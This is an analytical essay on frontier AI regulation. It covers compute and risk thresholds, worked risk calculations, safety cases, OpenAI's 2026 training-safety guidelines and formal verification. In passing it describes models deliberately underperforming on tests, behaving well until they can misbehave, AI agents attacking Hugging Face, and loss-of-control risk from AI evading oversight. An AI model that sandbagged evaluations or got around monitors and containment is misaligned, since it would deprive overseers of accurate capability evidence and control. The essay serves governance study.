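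The most important defence of compute thresholds is that they should only determine which models a developer must test. Transformer agrees that it would be foolish to let compute alone decide whether a model is released, and argues that any restrictions should depend on the test results. On this view, it is easy to justify a false alarm that makes a large developer run some unnecessary tests. It is harder to justify missing a dangerous model because it falls below the threshold and nobody has to examine it. Executive Order 14110 addressed this problem for biological models by setting a lower threshold, and a legislature could do the same in other areas. New York may use compute as more than a filter, since a proposed second version of the RAISE Act could limit the computing resources that AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

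### Achiam's alternative

Achiam would prefer a trigger based on what a model might reasonably be expected to do, which is closer to what regulators care about. Such a trigger would cover a small model designed to engineer viruses and could exempt a huge one that only forecasts the weather. It has a precedent in SB 1047, which required developers to assess before release whether a model was "reasonably capable" of causing critical harm.

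Hooker's objection to compute thresholds also applies to Achiam's alternative, which depends on what was reasonable to expect of a model before anyone had tested it. Suppose two companies plan identical training runs. One studies its smaller models carefully, predicts that the new one will be good at cyberattacks, and accepts the law's duties. The other does little research and sincerely expects nothing dangerous. If the law relies on each company's own expectation, the second avoids those duties because it did less research. If the law relies on what a competent developer would have expected, a regulator or court has to reconstruct that forecast, and Hooker's evidence suggests that researchers are not good at predicting which abilities will emerge at a given scale.

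SB 53 provides criteria for comparing the two triggers. It requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, and to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the decision is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold does well on all three criteria, but a reasonable-expectation trigger does badly unless it includes a list of warning signs, such as a high score on a named test or a similar model that has already proved dangerous.

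Combining the two triggers would probably work better than using either alone. Every model above a compute line would need testing, as would any smaller model that showed one of the listed signs. Transformer notes that some versions of SB 1047 similarly covered models whose abilities matched those of models above the line. The final bill left that clause out. Restoring it would help with small, dangerous models, but it would not have settled the cases of June 2026, because Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were plainly models that any such law should cover.

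## Proposals for numerical limits on acceptable risk

Regulators can use a compute threshold to decide which models to test, but not how much risk to accept. SB 1047 described the limit on risk with the word "unreasonable", and OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants set numerical limits, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommended that AI companies begin to do the same.

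At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that 27 countries and the EU also announced that they would define such thresholds before the next summit, in France. But the companies' pledge let them base thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or how they deployed a model, and most chose capabilities.

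### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues give an example of a risk threshold under which a model must not add more than a stated number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a stated amount of economic damage. A capability threshold would instead be based on whether the model can, for instance, find unknown flaws in well-protected software.

A risk threshold and a capability threshold can lead to different conclusions about the same model. A model that finds software flaws poses less risk if only vetted defenders can use it than if anyone can download its weights. The risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how quickly software companies fix flaws. A risk threshold accounts for these factors, which a capability threshold on its own leaves out.

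Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because a capability matters only for the harm it may lead to. A limit on harm also stays relevant longer than any particular test. For example, a limit on the yearly chance of a major cyberattack would still apply after models had mastered a benchmark such as ExploitBench.

The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), attributes this to a lack of historical data, the possibility of new kinds of failure, and the difficulty of modelling how AI and society affect each other.

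Koessler and colleagues advised companies to use risk thresholds indirectly at first. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, use that limit to help set its capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. If risk estimates became more reliable, companies could use risk thresholds more directly.

The Frontier Model Forum also favoured capability thresholds, which it called an "effective compromise" between risk and compute thresholds. But companies seem to have adopted them without first stating a clear limit on risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify.

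### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites two precedents for numerical risk limits. One is 1988 guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, which set a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely. For a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year, that limit allows an average of one such failure every 20 years.

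In a 2020 document, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the plant's operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In both industries a public regulator, rather than the companies, sets the limits.

Engineers can show that a design meets such a limit without waiting for crashes, because they have data on how often parts fail. Suppose a plane becomes uncontrollable only if two systems fail in the same hour, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10 billion, which is within the limit. This reasoning is much weaker for an AI model's safeguards, because an attacker who finds a way past one filter may be able to use the same trick on the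 next.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A regulator decides that no model may add more than 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. Analysts estimate that there are ten attempts a year, and that the model would raise the success rate of each attempt from 0.01% to 0.1%. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is

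1 − (1 − success rate per attempt)^10.

The risk is about 0.1% without the model and 1.0% with it, an increase of about 0.9 percentage points. Safeguards that stop 90% of the added risk leave 0.09 points, which is nine times the limit, so the model fails. The last column of the table shows the result if the analysts' estimate of the increase was ten times too high.

| | Analysts' estimate | Rise ten times smaller |
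|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt without the model | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Success rate per attempt with the model | 0.1% | 0.019% |
| Added yearly chance of an attack | 0.9 points | 0.09 points |
| Added chance after safeguards | 0.09 points | 0.009 points |
| Verdict at a limit of 0.01 points | Fail | Pass |

The model and its safeguards are the same in both columns, so the difference in verdict comes entirely from the estimate. The other two inputs matter just as much, since the model would also pass if there was only one attempt a year or if the safeguards stopped 99% of the added risk. If all three estimates were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the true figure could be as low as a third of the limit or more than 200 times it. The historical record cannot show which estimate is right, because at ten attempts a year and a success rate of 0.01%, analysts would expect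 one success in a thousand years.

A developer that wanted to release the model could, without lying, choose the most favourable estimate that experts would still consider reasonable.

Raman and colleagues write that an evaluator can deal with this uncertainty by requiring either the average estimate or the upper end of the confidence interval to be below the threshold. The choice can determine whether a model passes. Claude Opus 4's average uplift was below Anthropic's threshold for minimal risk, but the upper end of its range was not, and Anthropic took the cautious view. A regulator that did the same with the hypothetical model would refuse to approve it until the estimates improved, which could take years.

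The example also illustrates Koessler and colleagues' indirect method. With ten attempts a year and safeguards that stop 90% of the added risk, the success rate per attempt could rise from 0.01% to 0.02% before the model reached the limit. The capability threshold would be the ability to double an attacker's chance of success, and evaluators would look for test results indicating that a model had this ability. This threshold depends on the same uncertain estimates, but experts could argue about them in advance, when no particular model was awaiting release and a developer would have less to gain from a low figure.

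### Better estimates

Researchers have begun to build the risk models that such calculations need. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a method in which analysts break an attack into steps, use past frequencies, case studies and expert judgement to estimate the risk without AI, and then estimate how much AI adds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to scenarios such as phishing and ransomware attacks on small companies.

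Cybercrime is a sensible place to start because it is common enough to provide data. Mass-casualty attacks are much rarer, and scenarios where people lose control of an AI system have no past frequency to use as a baseline.

Numbers influenced release decisions in 2026, but those OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra's biology rating measured the model's ability, not the likelihood of harm. A high score on a virology test does not show how much more likely an attack has become. In September, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still described the industry's thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. It argued that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" refer to a real concern but are too imprecise to enforce consistently.

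### Absolute and marginal baselines

The limit in the worked example applied to marginal risk. No model could have met a limit of the same size on the total chance of an attack, because that chance was already 0.1% without AI. For dangers that exist anyway, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the increase in risk. They say companies should express that increase in absolute rather than relative terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

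A limit on marginal risk needs a baseline, and the baseline can rise with each release. Suppose a regulator allows each model to add 0.01 points to the yearly chance of an attack compared with the model before it, and 20 developers release models one after another that each add exactly that much. Every model passes, but together they add 0.2 points, 20 times the amount the regulator meant to allow. If the regulator had compared each model with the world before the first release, the second model would have failed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this gradual rise "risk creep".

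The same report shows that companies used different baselines in mid-2025. Anthropic initially compared its models with resources available in 2023, while Meta and Microsoft compared theirs with current tools, including other companies' models. OpenAI used tools available in 2021 as the baseline for its biology threshold, according to an appendix to the Frontier Model Forum's biosafety brief. The same model could therefore provide significant uplift by OpenAI's measure and very little by Meta's.

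The Frontier Model Forum warns that a fixed baseline could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. As one solution, it suggests that developers keep their safety standards at least as strict as the industry's current ones and share information about their safeguards. Under this approach, as under OpenAI's competitor clause, the whole industry could still lower its standards together.

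Koessler and colleagues also warn that if companies include the models they expect competitors to release in their baselines, each may act recklessly because it expects the others to. Google DeepMind's framework already allows comparisons with competitors.

Raman and colleagues call the use of existing models as a baseline a "slippery slope", especially for open weights, which a developer cannot withdraw. They argue that a developer must not justify an open release by comparing it with its own previous open release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) is more accepting of such comparisons. It says that a model that only copies cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk, but warns that a comparison on release day cannot determine how much harm may follow.

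European transport regulators avoid the drift by requiring that a new system bring no more risk than the best existing ones. This works partly because new trains replace old ones, whereas a new AI model often adds to those already in use. A closer equivalent for AI would be a fixed limit on the total risk from all models, but someone would have to divide it between companies. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget" that sets a limit for each component of a single AI system, which doesn't solve the problem of dividing a total between companies.

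### The Oxford survey

The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative published in August 2025, is the best evidence of what experts thought of these ideas. Researchers from Oxford, the OECD and GovAI invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, mostly from the OECD's AI network, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though many skipped some of them.

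| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay below a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
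| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts wanted risk thresholds to inform decisions but did not agree that they should determine them. The average response was 0.00 on whether a model that exceeds a risk threshold should face a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment. The survey attributes this mainly to unreliable estimates. Participants agreed, with an average of 1.49, that a company should examine such a model further before deploying it. This is a modest consequence, because the company could then release the model unchanged.

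They also supported a two-limit system like the one for British nuclear plants, with an unacceptable level, a broadly acceptable level, and a duty to reduce risks between the two unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. But they gave only lukewarm support to each method of setting the limits, with expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis all scoring about 0.6.

Support for deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds came mostly from outside industry. Participants from companies rated a statement supporting this approach at −0.08, while everyone else rated it at 0.70. The survey may also overstate enthusiasm for thresholds in general, because it had no question about whether they were a good idea. Schuett, the survey's lead author, had co-written the 2024 proposal.

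### Berkeley's recommendations

Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to write thresholds that companies and governments could adopt. They covered eight kinds of risk, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and economic disruption, and argued for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety.

They recommended wide safety margins. For a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, they suggested a threshold about halfway to the level of a human expert. They also argued that some thresholds should apply regardless of safeguards, because users can get around or remove almost all of them. Under that rule, the model in the worked example would add 0.9 points, 90 times the limit.

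For weapons, a model crosses their threshold if it is "substantially more useful" than sources such as the internet and scientific literature. They define "substantial" only as more than detectable. Their example of a detectable effect that might not be significant is a 10% improvement on a single measure, such as accuracy. Judging by Anthropic's trial with human participants, Claude Opus 4 would arguably have crossed this threshold.

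Most of the risk figures in Raman and colleagues' recommendations are placeholders. One sample threshold refers to AI that speeds up machine learning research by "y%" with a "z%" increase in the likelihood of losing control. Raman and colleagues say a threshold should be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. Their samples cannot meet that test until someone replaces the letters with numbers. But they presented the paper as a starting point and wanted a wide range of people to help choose the figures.

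An official in June 2026 could therefore have used a sound existing format for a risk limit, but would have had to choose the number. The official would also have needed the developer's evidence to estimate the risk, and a rule for what to do if the estimate exceeded the limit.

### Who should choose the number

One objection to all these proposals is that acceptable risk is a political question, which neither researchers nor companies have the authority to answer. Raman and colleagues point out that a richer country may be able to absorb damage that would be catastrophic for a poorer one. People also disagree about how much benefit would justify a small chance of disaster. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies, agrees that the final decision requires public debate.

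Koessler and colleagues agree that the choice is difficult, but reply that companies already make it implicitly. A developer that releases a model has accepted whatever risk remains, even if it never estimated the amount. In the worked example, a company that released the model without calculating the risk would still have accepted an extra 0.09 points. Leaving the limit unstated makes that decision harder for the public to see and challenge.

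This reply is convincing about who decides now, but it does not show that a company's own number would be any more legitimate. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, add that food and drug manufacturers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their products' safety. They also doubt that industry bodies can fill the role, because the leading developers fund those bodies almost entirely.

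The UK's nuclear regulator publishes numerical limits on the risk of death, so the subject is not too sensitive for a public body to state a number. Elected officials, however, may not want to endorse a specific chance of mass death as acceptable.

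## Safety cases

A regulator that had set a limit on risk would still need a way to tell whether a particular model stayed within it. In several older industries, the company that wants to run a dangerous system must itself argue, in a document called a safety case, that the system stays within the limit. The company supports its argument with evidence and keeps the document up to date from the start of development until it retires the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal start of the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

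British law later required safety cases for offshore oil platforms, after explosions and fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. It also required them from railway operators when the government privatised the railways in the 1990s. Air traffic services and military aircraft need them too.

A company writing a safety case chooses its own tests and has to convince an assessor that they are enough, whereas under the pressure-vessel code every manufacturer runs the same test. Safety cases suit systems too new or unusual for a fixed test, but they rely on the assessor to notice what the company left out.

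Assessors do not always notice flaws in a safety case. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, which had a safety case, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk, but the people responsible had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe and had treated the work as paperwork. He proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that assessors would concentrate on what could go wrong (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, *Safety Cases*, 2024).

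### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a diagram. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses a notation whose main parts are claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "this model cannot help cyberattackers". The top claim is too broad to test, so an argument breaks it into narrower claims, until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. The evidence can be test scores, expert opinion, development records, independent reviews or, in principle, a mathematical proof.

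Goemans and colleagues mostly used two kinds of argument, decomposition and substitution. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. A developer might argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it cannot help with any of five kinds of attack. This works only if the five cover everything important and their combined risk is also acceptable. Substitution replaces something hard to test with something similar but easier to test, such as a set of exercises in place of a real attack. This works only if the exercises are realistic enough.

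The developer has to state these conditions as separate claims in the case. It should also list "defeaters", reasons the evidence might not support a claim. One defeater in the template is that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly on.

### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

Clymer and colleagues sorted arguments that an AI system is safe into four types. They explained the types with the example of showing that a robber will not steal a diamond.

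- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. (The robber is an infant.)
- Control: the model might be able to, but the developer's restrictions prevent it. (The robber is in jail.)
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause serious harm but reliably behaves as intended. (The robber does not steal.)
- Deference: a credible AI adviser judges that the model is safe. (The head of the security firm vouches for the diamond.)

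They expected developers to start with inability arguments and move down the list as models improved. They rated inability arguments based on capability tests as strong in two respects: developers could already make them, and assessors could be very confident in them if a model fell far short of every dangerous capability. But they rated these arguments weak for very capable models, because an AI system that could automate half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

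The later types of argument need research that nobody had finished in 2024. To argue that a model is trustworthy, for example, a developer has to rule out rare inputs that trigger terrible behaviour, and also the possibility that the model is behaving well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Arguments that defer to an AI adviser require the same assurance about the adviser.

Clymer and colleagues also described how a regulator could use a safety case to make decisions. The developer would have to show that the chance of a catastrophe during a set period was below a limit, such as 0.1%, with lower limits for worse catastrophes. Independent experts would argue the opposing side in a risk case. Auditors would keep checking after the release, and the regulator would withdraw approval if new evidence undermined the safety case. Where possible, the regulator would turn its guidance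 on judging cases into fixed requirements, as aviation regulators have done for the accuracy of navigation systems. On this view, safety cases are a way to reach the kind of standard Achiam wanted.

### The UK institute's templates

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced in August 2024 that it would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed, focusing on autonomy and loss of control. Others were working on nearer-term systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) outlined a case in which a developer shows that a model stays below a series of capability "red lines", but did not claim that such a case would be sufficient.

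Goemans and colleagues at GovAI and the institute published a detailed safety case template for cyber risk that November. It sets out the structure of an inability argument, and the developer supplies the results. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* described the template as usable for some AI systems of the time. In February 2025, the institute published papers on how safety cases could help developers carry out their safety frameworks.

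The template divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel. For conventional attacks, the developer tests whether the model can help with the easiest ones that would cause unacceptable harm. If it cannot, it is unlikely to help with harder ones. The developer cannot design tests for attacks nobody has imagined, so for novel attacks it has to monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case when threats change, and be able to take the model offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues acknowledged that harm might come faster than the developer can react, and that a company has strong commercial reasons not to shut down its own product.

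The top claim in the template is that the model poses no "unacceptable" risk, the same kind of wording that made SB 1047 hard to apply. Goemans and colleagues chose it deliberately because they thought that a number would suggest a precision evaluators could not deliver, and that someone other than the writer of the case had to decide what was acceptable. A safety case therefore needs a risk threshold set elsewhere, although the template contains precise thresholds at lower levels.

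### A small inability case

The following example is a simplified version of the template for one kind of attack. The model and all the scores are invented.

A developer plans to sell access to a model for a year while keeping the weights on its own servers. The top claim in its safety case is that the model cannot meaningfully help a technical non-expert break into a water company's network. Goemans and colleagues define a technical non-expert as someone like a data analyst, who knows little about security and has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. Help counts as meaningful if it lets this person perform as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.

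The developer next lists the risk models, which describe who might attack what, and how. After consulting security experts, it settles on two. The attacker could find and exploit an unknown flaw in the water company's software, or trick an employee into revealing a password. The developer also has to claim that it has not missed an easier route, and get the experts to confirm this.

Testing the model on a real water company would be illegal and dangerous, so the developer chooses proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that require the same skills. To set the threshold, it measures how well apprentices do on these tasks using only internet search. It then tests non-experts with and without the model. It also tests the model working alone, because an attacker could hand the whole job to an AI agent.

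| Successes out of 40 | Non-expert alone | Non-expert with the model | Model alone | Threshold (apprentice alone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an unknown flaw in a program | 2 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| Exploit a flaw after learning where it is | 3 | 6 | 7 | 14 |
| Get a volunteer to reveal a test password | 4 | 7 | 5 | 13 |

Every score is well below its threshold, and luck is an unlikely explanation. If the model could really find 30% of such flaws, as the apprentices did, and the tasks were independent, it would find six or fewer only about 2% of the time.

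However, the top claim is about what the model could do for an attacker, and the scores show only what it did in the tests. The developer therefore has to claim that the tests brought out the model's full ability. Its evidence is that the model found three flaws with simple instructions and six after engineers gave it better tools and trained it on worked solutions. Further attempts did not raise the score, and an outside reviewer checked the records.

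Attackers may discover techniques that the engineers missed, so the developer assumes that an attacker could get up to 1.5 times the engineers' best score on each test. For finding flaws, that would be nine, which is still below the threshold of 12. The other two scores also stay below their thresholds, so the argument holds.

The conclusion covers only one kind of attack by one kind of attacker, for one year. It would not support publishing the weights, which would give attackers unlimited time to improve the model.

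### The step that fails first

Suppose the developer trains two stronger models, whose scores on the other tests rise in proportion to their scores for finding flaws.

| Finding flaws, out of 40 | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score in testing | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| Score an attacker might reach (1.5 times) | 9 | 13.5 | 19.5 |
| Threshold | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Does the case hold? | Yes | No | No |

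The third model fails the test. The second passes, but its safety case still fails because the margin is now too small to cover what the engineers might have missed, so the developer can no longer assume that the test showed the model's full strength. A developer that looked only at the score would release the second model.

The developer could try to make the case hold by testing more thoroughly. If it could show that attackers would reach at most 1.2 times its own best score, the second model's figure would fall to 10.8 and the case would hold. But this is harder to show for a more capable model, which may deliberately underperform on the tests. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that current models were very unlikely to be able to do this, but OpenAI has since doubted that it could catch GPT-6 Astra underperforming deliberately.

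Training the model on worked solutions is the main defence against a model hiding its abilities, because it would be hard for a model to keep failing tasks it is being trained to complete. Clymer and colleagues considered this the best method available, but warned that researchers had a limited understanding of when it reveals a model's full abilities.

Developers can now seldom use inability arguments about cyberattacks for the most capable models. GPT-6 Astra broke into the institute's simulated network about two years after the institute helped write the template. A developer with such a model has to argue instead that its safeguards will work, as OpenAI did when it released Astra. The template can still help with weaker models and with other dangers, if someone can write suitable proxy tasks.

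### OpenAI's guidelines for frontier training

Most of this work was about releasing models, but developers also face risks earlier. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. By then, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the company was pausing some of its training.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news summary of the guidelines, describes three layers of protection that the documentation should cover:

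- Training: staff and automated tools check the training data and repair tasks that a model could cheat on. They also track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
- Containment: the company secures the isolated environments in which models run, keeps attacking them to find weaknesses, and stores tamper-proof records of what its AI agents do.
- Monitoring: monitors look for known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically.

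A colleague then writes a "dissent report", pointing out holes in the argument and estimating the risk independently, and the training team has to respond. The reviewers include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any reviewer can veto the run. In their performance reviews, the leaders responsible for the run also answer for the safety case and any incident.

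In the guidelines, OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate a safety case. After a serious incident, it wants researchers to run experiments to find the cause, and the company to publish the findings and tell affected outsiders promptly. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that the company should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that it can undo the effects.

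OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". A new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, so evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one. This concern is fair, and the second model's failure in the worked example is a simple case of it. But because full safety cases are only an aspiration, a run can go ahead with documentation that OpenAI itself considers less rigorous than a safety case.

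The automatic pause is the strongest part of the guidelines because it ties a measurable event to a consequence and does not depend on anyone's willingness to stop. The dissent report is also a good idea, and resembles the risk case that Clymer and colleagues recommended. But they wanted independent experts to write the risk case, whereas OpenAI assigns the dissent report to a colleague of the people who want to go ahead.

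In October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, who had co-written the UK template, Jasmine Wang, who had co-led the company's safety cases programme, and Mikita Balesni, who worked on alignment evaluations. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, said that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and acknowledged that other versions of events were circulating. If they are right about the effect on their colleagues, dissent reports will probably be milder than they should be.

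| | Clymer and colleagues | UK cyber template | OpenAI's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Deployment of advanced AI, including to staff | Release of a model, for cyber misuse only | Frontier reinforcement learning runs |
| Measurement | Depends on the type of argument | Proxy tasks, with human scores for comparison | Data checks, attacks on containment and monitoring |
| Pass mark | A probability that the regulator sets | Help that stays below the next skill level | Approval by every senior reviewer |
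| Consequence of a fail | No deployment, or loss of approval | A revised case and, in an emergency, withdrawal | No run, or a pause |
| Outside verification | Independent risk cases and auditors | Independent review of tests and records | Auditors with enough access to check the case |

### Whether the evidence has to come first

Three days before OpenAI published its guidelines, Ajeya Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the discussion of verifying and auditing safety cases was premature. Cotra works with METR but wrote in a personal capacity. Cotra's concern there is loss of control, where AI systems undermine or escape human oversight, rather than misuse by people.

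Cotra thinks that reducing this risk to an acceptable level will probably require industry-wide technical standards. To write them, people first need a shared understanding of how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and how well that works. Cotra argues that they do not have one. Companies' claims are too general to confirm or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model would try to take control, and it is hard to tell whether models have simply learned to pass the existing tests.

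An auditor would therefore have little to check. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that readers can reach their own conclusions. Competitors could then copy effective safety methods, which they seldom learn about privately. Scientists who do not profit from faster development could help set the standards. The public could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra admits there are limits. METR's own report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

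Supporters can reply that writing a safety case is a good way to find out which evidence is missing. Goemans and colleagues argue similarly that even an imperfect case shows where people disagree and how the reasoning could fail. The worked example supports this. The test scores alone looked reassuring, and only the requirement to defend the full-strength assumption exposed the problem with the second model. Similarly, METR could find the weak claim in Anthropic's first Risk Report because the company had written its argument down.

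This reply works best for misuse, where a developer can turn a vague claim into a score on a task. It is weaker for the risk that concerns Cotra. A developer can write "the model will not undermine human control" at the top of a diagram and divide it into smaller claims, but will eventually need a test that nobody has invented. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, reaches a similar conclusion from within safety engineering. Engineers normally start by deciding where the system ends and its surroundings begin, and what conditions it will operate in. Long argues that applying these methods to a very capable AI system immediately raises unsolved scientific questions.

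If a company shows its safety case only to its own executives and a few auditors, outside scientists cannot help fill the gaps in it. Even a published case may be hard to check. *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* (Tang, 2026) points out that outsiders cannot confirm that the system an auditor tested is the one the company is running, or that the test transcripts are complete. Makers of operating systems have dealt with a similar problem by giving each component a hash value, a kind of digital fingerprint.

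Cotra is therefore right that safety cases cannot replace public evidence, but developers can work on both at once. They could publish incomplete cases now, with the unsupported claims marked, and investigators could use them to decide what to study. Requiring developers to make a safety case also gives officials a reason to withhold approval when evidence is missing, which a call for more evidence does not.

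## Guaranteed safe AI and formal specifications

Some researchers want to require a mathematical proof of safety, or at least a calculated upper limit on the chance of harm, before the most dangerous AI systems are used. Developers can make a safety case without such a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI". Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI.

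They argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence, because testers can try only some of the possible inputs. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for several months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its launch. They compare AI to early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers developed a better theory of structures.

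### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A guarantee of this kind has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or an upper limit on the chance that it does not, assuming that the world model is right.

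Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
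| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above on its scale. At level 8, evaluators can stop after a limited time and know how much they have left uncovered. Most of the tests in company frameworks would rank much lower, since ad hoc testing is level 1 and a standard set of tests is level 2.

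### A tank that cannot overflow

A water tank example with invented figures shows how the parts fit together. The tank holds 1,000 litres, and a controller reads the water level once a minute. If the reading is 950 litres or less, the controller opens the inlet valve for the next minute. Otherwise it keeps the valve closed.

The specification is that the tank never contains more than 1,000 litres. The world model has three assumptions: at most 30 litres a minute flow in through the open valve, nothing flows in when it is closed, and the sensor is never wrong by more than 10 litres.

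If the tank starts with no more than 1,000 litres, the verifier has to check only two cases:

- The reading is 950 or less. The true level is then at most 960, so a minute later it is at most 990.
- The reading is above 950. The valve is closed, so the level cannot rise.

The tank therefore never overflows, however long the controller runs. The proof covers every possible pattern of inflow within the limit, which no number of tests could do, so nobody has to predict the inflow exactly. Specialists call such a cautious model a sound over-approximation, and here it reduces the tank's usable capacity by only about 5%.

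However, if the valve sticks open at a reading of 951, the tank could overflow in less than 90 seconds. The proof would still be valid, but it would no longer describe the tank. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. If the chance that the world model is wrong in any one step is at most ε, then over n steps

chance that the specification holds ≥ (1 − ε)^n.

Over the 525,600 minutes in a year, an ε of one in a million per minute gives a guarantee of only about 59%. An ε of one in a billion gives about 99.95%, but the engineers then have to show that the assumptions fail no more than about once in 1,900 years. The guarantee is only as reliable as this estimate of the failure rate, which cannot be derived mathematically.

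### The same form applied to weapons

A regulator could try to write "this model does not help anyone build a weapon" in the same way. For every user and every conversation, the specification might be

chance of a weapon with the model's answers − chance without them ≤ a stated limit.

Nobody can calculate either chance for a particular conversation. An explanation of how to grow bacteria could help a brewer, a medical student or an attacker. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty with a similar example, a chatbot that never gives harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

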